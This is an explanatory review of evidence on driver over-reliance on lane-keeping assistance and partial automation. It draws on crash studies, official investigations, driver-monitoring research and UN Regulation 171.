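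Yang and colleagues compared silent seconds with seconds in which the driver was also not steering but both the display and the other camera showed the lane as detected. The median SDLP over the next three seconds was 12.2 cm after a silent second and 4.2 cm after a comparison second. Much of that gap reflects differences in speed, bends and vehicle model. After adjusting for these, the researchers estimated that SDLP was about 60% higher after a silent second.

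The result is an association, and the adjustment cannot remove one weakness. The car's position in the lane came from the same camera whose low confidence defined the silent seconds, and low-confidence readings jump around more, which looks like weaving. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the noise but point out that the difference was just as large on clear markings and in daylight. That is only partly reassuring, because the camera's confidence was low in those silent seconds too. On straight roads, the car appeared to move more than 50 cm within three seconds after 36% of silent seconds, compared with 3% of the others. Some of that movement is probably measurement error.

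The 47% figure also depends on the assumption that the car's camera and the other camera fail independently. Both film the same road and may fail together, in which case the figure would make the display look better than it is. When the researchers allowed for this, their estimate fell to between 39% and 45%.

The figure could also be wrong in the opposite direction. On bends, the other camera's confidence falls and drivers steer hard, so these two signals can agree even when the lines are not degraded. The model would count some of that agreement as degradation that the display had missed. The figure is therefore best read as how often the display shows a problem when another camera has one. Even so, the display never changes in half of such episodes, which makes it a poor basis for deciding when to look away.

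The study had only 500 silent seconds in which the driver was not steering. Only 55 of these were on highways, 61 were at night, and none were on wet roads. The study therefore cannot show how often displays stay silent in rain or spray, when a driver would most need them.

### How much failure a driver can afford

Whether relying on lane support pays depends on how often it fails unnoticed. Suppose a driver leaves the lane $M$ times per 1,000 km without assistance, $A$ times while relying on assistance that works, and $F$ times while relying on assistance that has failed without the driver noticing. If such failures take up a share $x$ of the driving, reliance reduces departures when

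$$(1-x)A+xF<M$$

which rearranges to

$$x<\frac{M-A}{F-A}$$

With invented rates of $M$ = 2, $A$ = 0.5 and $F$ = 12, the limit is 1.5/11.5, or about 13%. At these rates, if the system fails unnoticed for less than 13% of the distance, a driver who relies on it leaves the lane less often than without it.

The 48 silent seconds per hour are 1.3% of driving time. If they were all true failures, reliance would reduce departures from 2 to about 0.65 per 1,000 km. At that share, $F$ would have to reach about 113, more than 50 times the unassisted rate, before reliance stopped reducing departures. The share is probably lower in ordinary driving, because these recordings came from difficult roads. However, the formula ignores how severe departures are, and a departure that the driver notices late is more likely to end in a crash.

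Improving the system's performance while it works barely changes the limit, which would rise only from 13% to 17% even if $A$ fell to zero. Reducing $F$ matters much more. If $F$ is no higher than $M$, reliance is worthwhile however often the system fails, because the driver never does worse than when driving alone.

This is the case for bandwidth guidance with an attentive driver. Suppose its rates are $A$ = 1 and $F$ = 2, while strong continuous guidance has the earlier rates of $A$ = 0.5 and $F$ = 12. Continuous guidance then produces fewer departures only if it fails less than 4.8% of the time.

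The driver's state and the weather change all three rates. The figures below are invented too.

| | $M$ | $A$ | $F$ | Failing share at which reliance stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert driver, clear day | 2 | 0.5 | 12 | 13% |
| Tired driver | 10 | 1.5 | 30 | 30% |
| Driver who would be distracted anyway | 8 | 1 | 40 | 18% |
| Driver distracted only because of the assistance | 2 | 1 | 40 | 2.6% |
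| Alert driver in fog | 6 | 0.7 | 20 | 27% |

Fatigue raises $M$ so much that a tired driver can benefit even from a fairly unreliable system. But a tired driver also takes longer to notice a failure, so the same faults affect a larger share of the driving time.

Whether assistance benefits a distracted driver depends on what the driver would have done without it. A driver who would have read a message anyway benefits. A driver who reads it only because the car is steering should be compared with an attentive driver, and by that comparison is worse off if the system fails for more than 2.6% of the distance.

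Fog raises the limit as long as the failing share stays the same. If the fog also blinds the camera, that share might rise from 1% to 40%, and the driver would leave the lane 8.4 times per 1,000 km instead of 6.

An accurate display could raise the limit in every row. Suppose it reveals a share $q$ of the failures, and the driver responds by steering as carefully as without assistance. The limit becomes

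$$x<\frac{M-A}{qM+(1-q)F-A}$$

For the alert driver on a clear day, it rises from 13% to 22% with $q$ = 0.47, the average sensitivity in the recordings, and to 42% with Honda's 0.79. These increases assume that drivers look at the display and act on it. Yang and colleagues found no sign that they do. Drivers steered no harder after a "not detected" reading once the analysis accounted for the demands of the road.

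## What crash records and investigations show

Those calculations use invented rates because nobody has measured the real ones. Crash records allow a cruder test, which generally shows that cars with lane support leave the road modestly less often than similar cars without it. Crash records are much worse at showing whether drivers rely on the systems too much, and most of the evidence on that comes from official investigations of individual crashes.

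### Measuring risk without knowing the distance driven

Comparing crash rates requires knowing how far each group of cars travelled, which police reports don't record. Many studies instead estimate this by counting a type of crash that lane support should not affect, a method called quasi-induced exposure. They usually count how often cars are hit from behind, which depends mostly on how much the cars are on the road.

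*Estimating Effectiveness of Lane Keeping Assist Systems in Fatal Road Departure Crashes* (Scharber, 2024) is a study for the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It counts vehicles in fatal crashes from 2016 to 2022.

| | With lane-keeping assistance | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Left the road, no other vehicle involved | 519 | 1,775 |
| Struck from behind | 318 | 897 |
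| Ratio | 1.63 | 1.98 |

Cars with lane-keeping assistance had about 18% fewer fatal road departures than expected from their rear-end crashes (1.63 / 1.98 = 0.82). After Scharber adjusted for the driver, road, weather, vehicle model and model year, the reduction was 24% (95% confidence interval 2% to 42%).

The method works only if cars with and without the system are hit from behind equally often per kilometre. Women drove 52% of the struck cars with lane-keeping assistance and 42% of those without it. In New Zealand data that Scharber cites, women were hit from behind more often than expected for the distance they drove. If that is also true in the United States, the 24% estimate is somewhat too high.

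Scharber adjusted for alcohol but not for distraction or other kinds of impairment, because police record those unreliably. This prevents a direct test of whether tired or distracted drivers benefit most. Alcohol was a factor for 38% of the drivers who left the road with lane-keeping assistance and 40% of those who left it without. The first figure should be clearly lower if the system mainly helped impaired drivers, so the small difference is weak evidence that it does not. However, drunk drivers may not behave like sleepy ones, and some had probably switched the system off.

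### Estimates for warning and lane-keeping assistance

*Effects of lane departure warning on police-reported crash rates* (Cicchino, 2018) compared cars that had lane departure warning with the same models without it, using data from 25 US states for 2009 to 2015. The study counted single-vehicle, sideswipe and head-on crashes. Cars with the warning had 18% fewer of these crashes, 24% fewer with injuries and 86% fewer with deaths.

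The fatal-crash figure is hard to believe, given that the alarm reduced crashes overall by only 18%. Fatal crashes were too rare for Cicchino to adjust that figure for differences between drivers. Adjusting the other figures reduced the benefit to 11% for all crashes (p < 0.05) and 21% for injury crashes (p < 0.06), so more than a third of the apparent overall benefit came from differences between drivers.

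PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) has the largest data set, linking factory equipment records from nine carmakers to police reports from 16 states for 7.7 million vehicles in crashes. The table gives the estimated reduction in single-vehicle road departures compared with cars that had no lane support, with 95% confidence intervals. Rear-struck cars are again the control group, and a negative number would mean more crashes.

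| Equipment | All road departures | Moderate or worse injury | Serious or fatal injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 2% (−0.5 to 4.7) | 5% (−0.7 to 9.4) | Not significant |
| Warning and lane-keeping assistance | 5% (3.1 to 7.4) | 9% (5.1 to 13.2) | Not significant |
| Both, plus lane centring | 4% (1.3 to 7.4) | 11% (4.9 to 15.9) | 12% (0.9 to 21.2) |

Automatic emergency braking, by contrast, cut front-to-rear crashes by 49% in the same data. The lane-support benefit did not grow significantly between older and newer models. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (PARTS, 2025), another analysis of these vehicles, also found that the systems that steer had low benefits, which varied with the speed limit.

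At the other extreme, *Estimating the Real-World Benefits of Lane Departure Warning and Lane Keeping Assist* (Dean and Riexinger, 2022) estimated the share of relevant crashes prevented at 3% (±32 percentage points) for warning and 60% (±16) for lane-keeping assistance. It too used rear-struck cars as the control group. Its data came from a national sample of investigated crashes from 2017 to 2019, scaled up to represent the country. Even after scaling, only about 11,000 of the 471,000 vehicles that left their lane had lane-keeping assistance, so the 60% must rest on very few actual cars. Scharber left this study out of a comparison of earlier estimates, citing small samples or missing controls in the excluded work.

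The estimated reductions in road departures that Scharber compared ranged from 8% to 15%. One, for General Motors cars, was 15% overall and 22% for crashes with injuries. Costello's *Australian study says lane-keeping aids can save lives* reports that Monash University associated lane support with 22% fewer fatal or serious injury crashes.

Some of the gap between Scharber's 24% and the 5% from PARTS comes from what each counted. Scharber left out cars that had lost traction or swerved to avoid something, roads with limits below 40 mph (64 km/h), and snow and ice. PARTS counted road departures much more broadly. Ali, Terranova and colleagues found in *Characterization of Lane Keeping and Departure Scenarios Using Large-Scale Naturalistic Driving Data* that loss of control came before 22% of road-departure crashes in recordings of ordinary driving, and a gentle steering correction does little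 once a car is sliding.

If lane-keeping assistance prevents 24% of the crashes Scharber counted, but none of the 22% that begin with a loss of control and none of the roughly one-quarter on slow or snowy roads, it prevents about 0.24 × 0.78 × 0.75 = 14% of the total. That is close to the 12% reduction PARTS found in serious and fatal crashes for the best-equipped cars. The remaining difference could easily be chance, because Scharber's interval is wide.

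Lane support therefore seems to help on real roads, but much less than the simulator experiments suggested. In the truck experiment described earlier, lane support cut lane departures among distracted drivers by about two thirds. That experiment had clear lane lines, a system that was always on and no drunk drivers. It also counted line crossings, most of which would not have led to a crash.

### Partial automation adds little that anyone can detect

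Partial automation steers continuously, so it might prevent more lane departures than a system that acts only near the line. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, looked for that extra benefit in Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. The data covered 17 states, and odometer readings supplied the distance driven.

The table shows the crash rate for cars with partial automation divided by the rate for cars with only the relevant crash-avoidance system (lane-keeping assistance for lane departures, emergency braking for rear-end crashes). A ratio of 0.75 means 25% fewer crashes per mile.

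| | Nissan Rogue | BMW |
|---|---|---|
| Lane departures on motorways | 0.75 (0.56 to 1.00) | 0.89 (0.68 to 1.17) |
| Lane departures on motorways in the dark | 0.57 (0.35 to 0.94) | No significant difference |
| Lane departures on roads limited to 35 mph or less | 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) | No significant difference |
| Rear-end crashes on motorways | 0.74 (0.55 to 1.00) | Not analysed |
| Rear-end crashes on roads limited to 35 mph or less | 0.57 (0.41 to 0.80) | Not analysed |

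The first row shows about a quarter fewer lane departures for Rogues with Nissan's partial automation, but something other than the automation must explain at least part of the difference. Those Rogues also did better on slow roads, where the system's lane centring works only when following another vehicle and few drivers use it. Headlights may be part of the explanation, because IIHS rated some of the Rogue's headlights acceptable and others poor, and the advantage was larger in the dark. People who paid extra for the system may also drive differently. Cicchino concluded that there was no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

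The data don't show that it causes them, either. The BMW interval runs from 32% fewer lane departures to 17% more. The Rogue result is based on only 69 motorway lane departures in cars with partial automation. Nissan and BMW have since replaced these early systems.

Insurance claims show a similar pattern. In Highway Loss Data Institute studies described by Cicchino, Rogues with emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and partial automation brought no further reduction. On BMWs, adding adaptive cruise control to emergency braking raised the reduction from 13% to 25%, but adding lane centring did not raise it further. The claims data cover 85% of insured private vehicles in the United States, according to IIHS, but they don't show the type of road or whether the automation was active. A separate comparison, limited to motorways, also found no meaningful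 difference in crash risk between General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise.

### Why these numbers cannot isolate over-reliance

Nearly all the studies above record whether a car was factory-fitted with a system, but none records whether the system was on when the car crashed. Scharber cites research suggesting that perhaps half of drivers switch lane support off or never enable it. The IIHS dealership check described earlier found it on in 87% of cars, so the share of drivers who leave it off has probably fallen, but most of the crash data come from earlier years. The Rogue's lane-keeping assistance switched off after every trip, so drivers had to turn it back on each time.

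Drivers use partial automation even less consistently. In a Volvo trial that Cicchino cites, drivers had it on for an average of 8% to 20% of motorway distance, depending on the version, but individual drivers ranged from 0.2% to 65%. About 28% of the cars with Super Cruise never used it, and nearly half of the rest used it for less than 10% of the distance where it was available.

Counting only the kilometres driven with the system on creates a different problem, because drivers use it on easy roads. Interstates carried 26% of the distance driven in the United States in 2021 but had only 10% of the crashes. A system that had no effect on safety, but that drivers used only on interstates, would therefore appear to have 62% fewer crashes per mile than driving in general. Cicchino describes an analysis by Goodall that adjusted Tesla's published crash rates for the share of motorway driving.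 The adjusted gap between driving with and without Autopilot was smaller than Tesla had reported.

Cars with more equipment also differ from other cars in age, price and owner. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) reports that, in clear weather, cars with all three lane-support functions made up 9.9% of the cars in single-vehicle road departures and 15.1% of the rear-struck cars. The odds ratio from those shares is 0.62, which would suggest that the equipment prevents 38% of road departures. In the 2025 analysis, which adjusted for the car and the driver, the estimate was 4%. The two analyses may not define the unequipped cars identically, but most of the apparent benefit comes from something other than the equipment.

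The 2026 analysis also looked for conditions in which equipped cars do relatively badly. The table gives this crude odds ratio for several of them. The ratios are useful only for comparing conditions, and a higher one may mean that the systems help less.

| Condition | Share equipped, road departures | Share equipped, rear-struck | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 9.9% | 15.1% | 0.62 |
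| Fog or smoke | 8.4% | 12.9% | 0.62 |
| Two-lane road | 8.8% | 14.2% | 0.58 |
| Five-lane road | 11.5% | 14.7% | 0.75 |
| Driver aged 14–24 | 9.1% | 14.9% | 0.57 |
| Driver aged 75 or over | 11.9% | 16.9% | 0.66 |

PARTS found no significant effect of weather in general (p = 0.51), and fog appears to make no difference, but the data are too sparse to show whether lane support is more or less useful in fog. Only 843 of the road departures happened in fog or smoke, and about 70 of those cars had the equipment. The fog ratio could plausibly be anywhere between 0.47 and 0.82.

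The result for wide roads is odder, since lane support should work best on them. PARTS calls it somewhat counterintuitive and recommends more research. Drivers use lane centring mostly on wide roads, so they may rely on it too much there and pay less attention. Complicated markings at exits and merges could also explain the result. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without knowing which cars had the system on. Two-lane roads account for 63% of the single-vehicle road departures but only 31% of the rear-struck crashes, which may be one reason lane centring adds so little to the totals.

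Even perfect data on who had the system on would give only a net effect. Suppose drivers have it on for a share $u$ of their driving. Let $b$ be the share of departures it would prevent if they stayed as attentive as before, and $h$ the extra departures caused by their paying less attention, as a share of the original number. Then:

$$\text{measured reduction}=u\,(b-h)$$

If drivers have the system on half the time, a measured reduction of 5% means that $b-h$ is 10%. A weak system that nobody over-relies on ($b$ = 10%, $h$ = 0) would produce this result, and so would a strong system whose drivers lose three quarters of the benefit through over-reliance ($b$ = 40%, $h$ = 30%). Crash files also don't record whether the dashboard still showed the lane as detected after the car had stopped detecting it, a mismatch that Yang and colleagues found in half of the low-confidence episodes.

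### When the car steers off the road

Investigators can examine a single crash in far more detail than crash records provide, using the car's logs and sometimes the driver's phone. But they pick crashes because something went badly wrong, so their cases show how over-reliance can kill but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

In March 2018, a Tesla Model X with Autopilot on steered out of its lane as it approached a left-hand exit on a motorway in Mountain View, California. It entered the paved wedge between the motorway and the exit, sped up and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph (114 km/h), killing the driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in 2020 that Autopilot steered there because of its limitations. The NTSB also found that the driver failed to respond because of distraction, probably by a phone game, and over-reliance on Autopilot.

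The car detected no hands on the wheel for the last six seconds and travelled about 190 m in that time. This driver corrected none of the system's error, whereas the alert drivers in the camera-misalignment experiment corrected most of it.

NHTSA's own Autopilot investigation, which it closed in April 2024, gives a rough idea of how such crashes divide. The agency sorted 467 crashes into three groups:

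- **Hitting something ahead.** In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard.
- **Leaving the road in low grip.** In 145 crashes, the car left the road in conditions such as rain.
- **Leaving the road after an accidental switch-off.** In 111 crashes, the driver had turned off the automatic steering without meaning to, and the car left the road.

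The last group is the on-road equivalent of the mode confusion that Wilson and colleagues observed. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the checks on driver attention, and NHTSA opened a further inquiry in 2024 into whether the remedy was adequate.

A recent crash shows how a driver can rely on assistance that isn't on. Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, had used Tesla's Full Self-Driving for years. According to Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*, he told reporters in August 2026 that he had wrongly assumed the system was engaged and bent down to pick up his phone. The car veered into the oncoming lane, and he suffered broken bones and a concussion. This is his own account, not an official finding. If it is right, a tally based on whether the system was active would count the crash as manual driving, even though his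 trust in the system helped cause it.

### When the car keeps its lane and hits something

Other crashes happen while lane-keeping is working properly. In February and March 2024, Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial automation, hit stationary vehicles in their path on motorways in San Antonio and Philadelphia. Both crashes happened at night, and together they killed three people. The NTSB investigated both. NHTSA opened an inquiry that April and upgraded it in January 2025 to an engineering analysis, a stage that can precede a recall.

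Studies of lane departures would count neither crash. Yet the mechanism may be the same as in Mountain View, because a driver who trusts the steering and looks away also stops watching for stopped cars. Some of the harm from relying on lane centring could therefore appear in crash statistics as rear-end collisions.

The newest inquiry concerns a kit from Comma that owners install themselves to add automated steering and speed control to more than 350 existing car models. The kit is in more than 30,000 vehicles. TechRadar's *Comma’s self-driving car kit faces federal probe* reported on 29 September 2026 that NHTSA had opened an investigation after learning of five crashes, two of which had killed three people in total. Some of the cars had hit stopped or slow-moving vehicles in their own lane. The crash reports don't establish that the device was at fault or that the drivers were inattentive.

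NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, opened in October 2024, bears most directly on poor visibility. It began with four crashes in which the system was in use and sun glare, fog or airborne dust had made the road hard to see. One of the cars killed a pedestrian. The agency set out to examine whether the system could detect such conditions and respond properly. The fog simulator studies could not test this because their guidance always had the correct lane position.

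Some people use these systems because they see badly. Carscoops describes a 72-year-old Tesla owner who struggles to see at night and credits the car with keeping her from hitting a pedestrian. She may well be safer with it on most nights, but she is less able than most drivers to notice when the cameras miss something.

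## Driver monitoring, alerts and other limits on over-reliance

According to CarExpert's *Study shows how new car safety tech is driving people to distraction*, the regulator later found that some of the warnings Tesla added in its December 2023 recall were optional and that drivers could reverse them. Letting drivers switch off a safeguard makes it least useful to those who most need it.

Besides warning drivers, a car can lock them out of steering assistance after a lapse in attention or change how strongly it steers. Carmakers can also explain the system's limits better. Warnings and lockouts work only as well as the sensors that detect the lapse.

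### Sensing hands, eyes and head

A torque sensor in the steering column detects only force on the wheel, so it cannot distinguish a resting hand from no hand, and it registers a nudge from a knee as a hand. The Tesla Model 3s in the month-long Autopilot study by Mueller and colleagues relied on this type of sensor alone. Among the reminders that stopped at the first stage and that the researchers could code, 52% began when the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel. Drivers ended about two thirds of all reminders by moving the steering wheel and another 14% by turning a scroll wheel on it, which Autopilot accepted as a sign of attention.

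A driver-facing camera comes closer to measuring attention because it tracks where the eyes or head point, but darkness and sunglasses can hide the eyes. Partly for these reasons, the researchers had to leave out about a third of the first-stage reminders when they coded glances from video. Monitoring cameras often use infrared light, so they should work better at night.

IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024) describes how the institute tests both kinds of sensor. With the automation on, a test driver looks down at the middle of the steering wheel, first with the head facing forward and then with the head tilted. In other trials the driver holds a phone-sized foam block in both hands, with and without a weight strapped to the wheel, or covers the camera or their own face. The car must start an alert within 15 seconds, or 10 seconds if the driver covers the camera or face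 while the automation is running.

None of the first 14 systems rated met all the monitoring requirements, according to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*. Two Ford systems reacted immediately to a covered face or camera but did not detect when the driver's hands were busy with something else. A BMW system detected hands off the wheel but not a covered face or camera.

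Even a camera that tracked gaze perfectly would miss a driver who looks at the road without taking it in. Feng adds that a prompt changes the behaviour the camera then measures. A driver who looks up because of a prompt may not have understood the scene, and the gaze data would look the same whether or not they had.

### Reminders and lockouts

The Model 3's reminders began silently, with a grey icon on the central screen and a flashing blue light. If the driver did nothing for up to about 15 seconds, the icon turned red and the car beeped once, then twice. Finally it sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the drive.

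The 14 drivers triggered 3,858 reminders over 12,161 miles (about 19,600 km) with Autopilot on, or about one every 5 km. The table gives the researchers' estimates for the first and last weeks, but the lockout figures are counts.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Average length of a first-stage reminder | 3.5 s | 3.1 s |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
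| Average length of an escalated reminder | 15.6 s | 16.3 s |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

Drivers learned to respond to reminders before the first beep. Their lapses became shorter but much more frequent, so the total time with a reminder active barely changed. Multiplying the rate of reminders by their length gives roughly 16 minutes per 1,000 miles in the first week and 17 in the last. By the fourth week, drivers also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after a reminder ended.

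Fewer long lapses are a benefit because crash risk rises with the time a driver is disengaged. But IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) points out that short lapses can become so frequent that the attentive periods between them provide little benefit. The study could not determine which effect was larger because it examined only the reminders and the ten seconds before and after each one. It also had no comparison group of drivers without reminders, who might have become even less attentive.

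The first-stage reminder also reduced the share of time drivers spent looking at the road, from 77% just before it to 56% during it, mostly because they turned to the screen that displayed it. A vibrating wheel or a sound would avoid this.

The evidence on lockouts is thinner, since one driver accounted for 12 of the 16. Three of the four locked-out drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on within about five minutes. In eight of the nine lockouts that the researchers could code, the driver had a hand on the wheel when the sequence began, so some drivers may have been locked out for holding the wheel too still. Lockouts became rarer over the month, and Mueller and colleagues conclude that they deter misuse, which is plausible but rests largely on one driver's behavior.

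### More help or less for an impaired driver

A car that detects an impaired driver could steer more strongly or withdraw its help. *Online adaptation of the Level of Haptic Authority* (Benloucif and colleagues, 2019) describes haptic guidance that increases its authority when the driver is distracted. The 2021 experiment that tied authority to grip strength had a similar aim but mostly compared strong guidance with weak guidance.

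Strong guidance protects inattentive drivers but leaves the largest aftereffect. With adaptive authority, drivers would get strong guidance only while inattentive and would otherwise keep steering. However, drivers who notice that the car steers harder when they look away have a reason to look away. Even with fixed-strength guidance, Griffiths and Gillespie's drivers went about twice as long between glimpses of the road as they did without it. Higher authority also makes the system's errors harder to correct.

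In *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, Muslim and Itoh tested how the value of giving a system authority over steering depends on what it can detect. They used a simulator to test systems designed to stop drivers from changing lanes into a car that was hard or impossible to see. One system made the steering wheel much stiffer, but the driver could overpower it. Another disconnected the wheel and steered automatically. An adaptive system varied the stiffness with the other car's position and steered automatically only when that car was in the blind spot. The table gives the share of hazardous lane changes that ended in a collision.

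| | No assistance | Stiffer wheel | Automatic steering | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some hazards outside the system's detection | Not tested | 41% | 45% | Not tested |
| All hazards within its detection | 68% | 25% | 0% | 13% |

Full authority worked best when the system could detect every hazard, but it was no better than a stiff wheel when the system could not. Drivers trusted the adaptive version more than the automatic steering, even though the automatic steering had prevented every collision. Each cell in the second row comes from only ten drivers, and authority depended on the hazard rather than the driver's state. The results are still a reason not to give a system more authority over an impaired driver in conditions where its cameras may be failing.

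The best evidence for withdrawing assistance comes from the speeding experiment by Melman and colleagues, in which the prospect of losing the guidance seems to have kept drivers from speeding up. The same threat may discourage a driver from texting, which is a choice, as speeding is. But it cannot make a sleepy driver alert, because falling asleep is mostly involuntary.

The cost of a lockout also depends on the cause of the lapse. Take the invented departure rates used earlier for reliance on working assistance, ignore failures, and suppose the lockout comes with 100 km to go:

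| | Expected departures if assistance stays on | If the driver continues without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tired driver | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| Driver distracted only because of the assistance | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The lockout adds 0.1 departures for the distracted driver, but it could make up for that by deterring the same behaviour on later trips. It adds 0.85 for the tired driver, and would reduce departures on that trip only if more than 85% of tired drivers responded by stopping for the night.

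A torque sensor cannot distinguish between these two drivers, so a car that relies on one has to treat them alike. One solution is for the car to keep steering while it brings itself to a stop, and to restrict access to the assistance afterwards. Mueller and colleagues report that most systems with an emergency slowdown keep the car centred in its lane while it slows. The driver then loses steering help only once the car has stopped, although a car stopped in a motorway lane at night is also a hazard.

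Carmakers can also make it easier for the driver and the system to steer together. A system that switches off whenever the driver steers within the lane, as Autopilot does, may discourage drivers from steering. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that drivers whose systems allow shared steering are more inclined to take an active role. The study compared owners of different cars, who may have differed to begin with.

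### Training and explanation

Muslim and Itoh also tested driver training. Forty-two drivers came to the simulator once a week for four weeks and faced the same four kinds of hazardous lane change each time. They drove without assistance in the first week and with the adaptive system in the second, after reading its manual. In the third and fourth weeks they first practised with the system under instruction. Collisions fell from 77 in 168 lane changes in the first week to 26 in the second, 8 in the third and none in the fourth.

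Familiarity with the four hazards could explain much of the improvement, because the experiment had no group that practised without training. The drivers' trust fell after they first used the system, then rose with practice and became much more uniform by the last week. The system could handle all the hazards, so the drivers learned to cooperate with it when it was working, but not to recognise when it was failing.

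There is also evidence that the effect of explanation alone does not last. Drivers in Mueller and colleagues' study had half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour on the road before using Autopilot for a month, and many still became inattentive. Training seems more promising when drivers experience a limit of the system themselves, as those in Melman's study did during practice. Nobody has tested whether feeling lane centring disengage on a test track would make drivers more careful a year later.

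### What UN Regulation 171 requires

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from UNECE, the United Nations body that hosts international vehicle rules, entered into force in September 2024. It sets conditions for approving partial automation, which it calls driver control assistance, in countries that apply it. Its introduction describes the central problem of reliance, which is that drivers are more likely to trust a better system and supervise it less.

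The system must monitor both the driver's hands and eyes. The table gives the maximum time it may take to act after a lapse begins, at speeds above 10 km/h.

| | Hands off the wheel | Eyes off the road |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 s, or 10 s if the eyes are on the road | 5 s |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 15 to 20 s | 8 s |
| Order to take over control | No separate time | 13 s |
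| Car starts bringing itself to a stop | 25 to 30 s | 18 s |

These limits are much too slow to help a driver during a silent failure. The drifting car in the first section crosses the line after a little over four seconds, before the first request is due. The requests can only discourage long lapses, which makes a lapse less likely to coincide with a failure.

The regulation accepts a look of as little as 0.2 seconds as renewed attention, so a driver could try to reset the inattention timer with quick looks at the road. Manufacturers must therefore also respond to repeated short glances away, for example by requiring a longer look. After more than one emergency stop, the system must stay unavailable until the driver next starts the car.

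The regulation keeps the driver in charge by capping the force needed to override the steering at 50 N, about the weight of 5 kg hung from the rim. If the system reaches its limits and a front tyre begins to cross the line, it must keep assisting as far as it can and give a warning that includes sound or vibration.

In June 2026 the countries that apply the regulation adopted a new version, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), strengthened driver monitoring but also covered manoeuvres the car starts by itself off the motorway and periods when it does not ask for hands on the wheel. Norway objected that these additions might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. China asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting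 group replied that each version had added new uses and was not meant to fix safety faults. A separate April 2026 proposal, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would amend the previous version to allow driving without hands-on requests on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h.

Two further UN regulations cover systems that warn drivers, with or without lane centring. One is for systems that detect fatigue, and the other is for systems that detect a long look away from the road. Both passed by 35 votes to none (GlobalAutoRegs, *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System*, 2026; GlobalAutoRegs, *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*, 2026).

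### Ratings and national rules

IIHS rates safeguards rather than steering performance. The counts below cover the 14 systems in IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards*, all from cars of model years 2021 to 2024.

| | Good | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Driver monitoring | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Attention reminders | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Emergency procedures | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
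| Shared steering | 11 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Lexus Teammate was the best system overall in the IIHS ratings. General Motors' Super Cruise was the only system rated good for emergency procedures, but it was rated poor for driver monitoring and shared steering. The ratings are a checklist based on research on driver behavior, and IIHS has not shown that better-rated systems have fewer crashes. Some scores may no longer apply to the cars on sale because software changes quickly.

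Euro NCAP, the European consumer crash-test programme, also awards points for driver monitoring under its 2026 protocols, including the detection of distraction and fatigue. These points do not measure how well a tired driver and the assistance together keep the car in its lane.

The United States has no counterpart to Regulation 171. Mueller and colleagues describe the government's 2016 guidance on how driver assistance should communicate with drivers as nearly a decade out of date. In practice, the regulator acts after problems emerge, through recalls such as Tesla's. China was developing its own national standard when it questioned the UN amendments in January 2026.

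### Tired drivers, fog and the status display

Neither Regulation 171 nor the IIHS protocol tests how a tired driver performs with the assistance on. The regulation requires a way to check for a disengaged driver after a long period without input, and gives drowsiness as an example, but its list of features to test does not cover drowsiness. In the IIHS tests, a wide-awake driver pretends to be inattentive. A driver who is nearly asleep with eyes open and one hand on the wheel might pass every sensor check.

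IIHS tests only in daylight, on straight roads with clear lane lines, and never in rain or fog. Regulation 171 comes closer to covering poor visibility, because manufacturers must declare the conditions in which the system cannot work as intended, and the approval authority must see how the system reacts when it reaches one of these limits. But the authority and the manufacturer agree on the test scenario, and the authority may accept simulation or documents for other limits, so a system can be approved without being tested in real fog.

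The accuracy of the displayed status gets even less attention. Under Regulation 171, the system must tell the driver when it detects that it has reached a limit, but it need only "aim to" detect the limit. Manufacturers must document any limits the system cannot detect and explain why these do not make it unsafe. The clauses on driver information set no maximum for how often the display may be wrong. Manufacturers' yearly reports must count the times the system switched itself off at a limit, which leaves out the silent failures that Yang and colleagues found.

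The regulation also counts looking at the instrument panel as looking away from the road. That is sensible as a rule about attention, but it means a driver has to look away to learn whether the car can still detect the lane. A sound or vibration would let the driver keep watching the road. Approval authorities could check the display on worn markings and in spray by comparing it with a second camera, as Yang and colleagues did.
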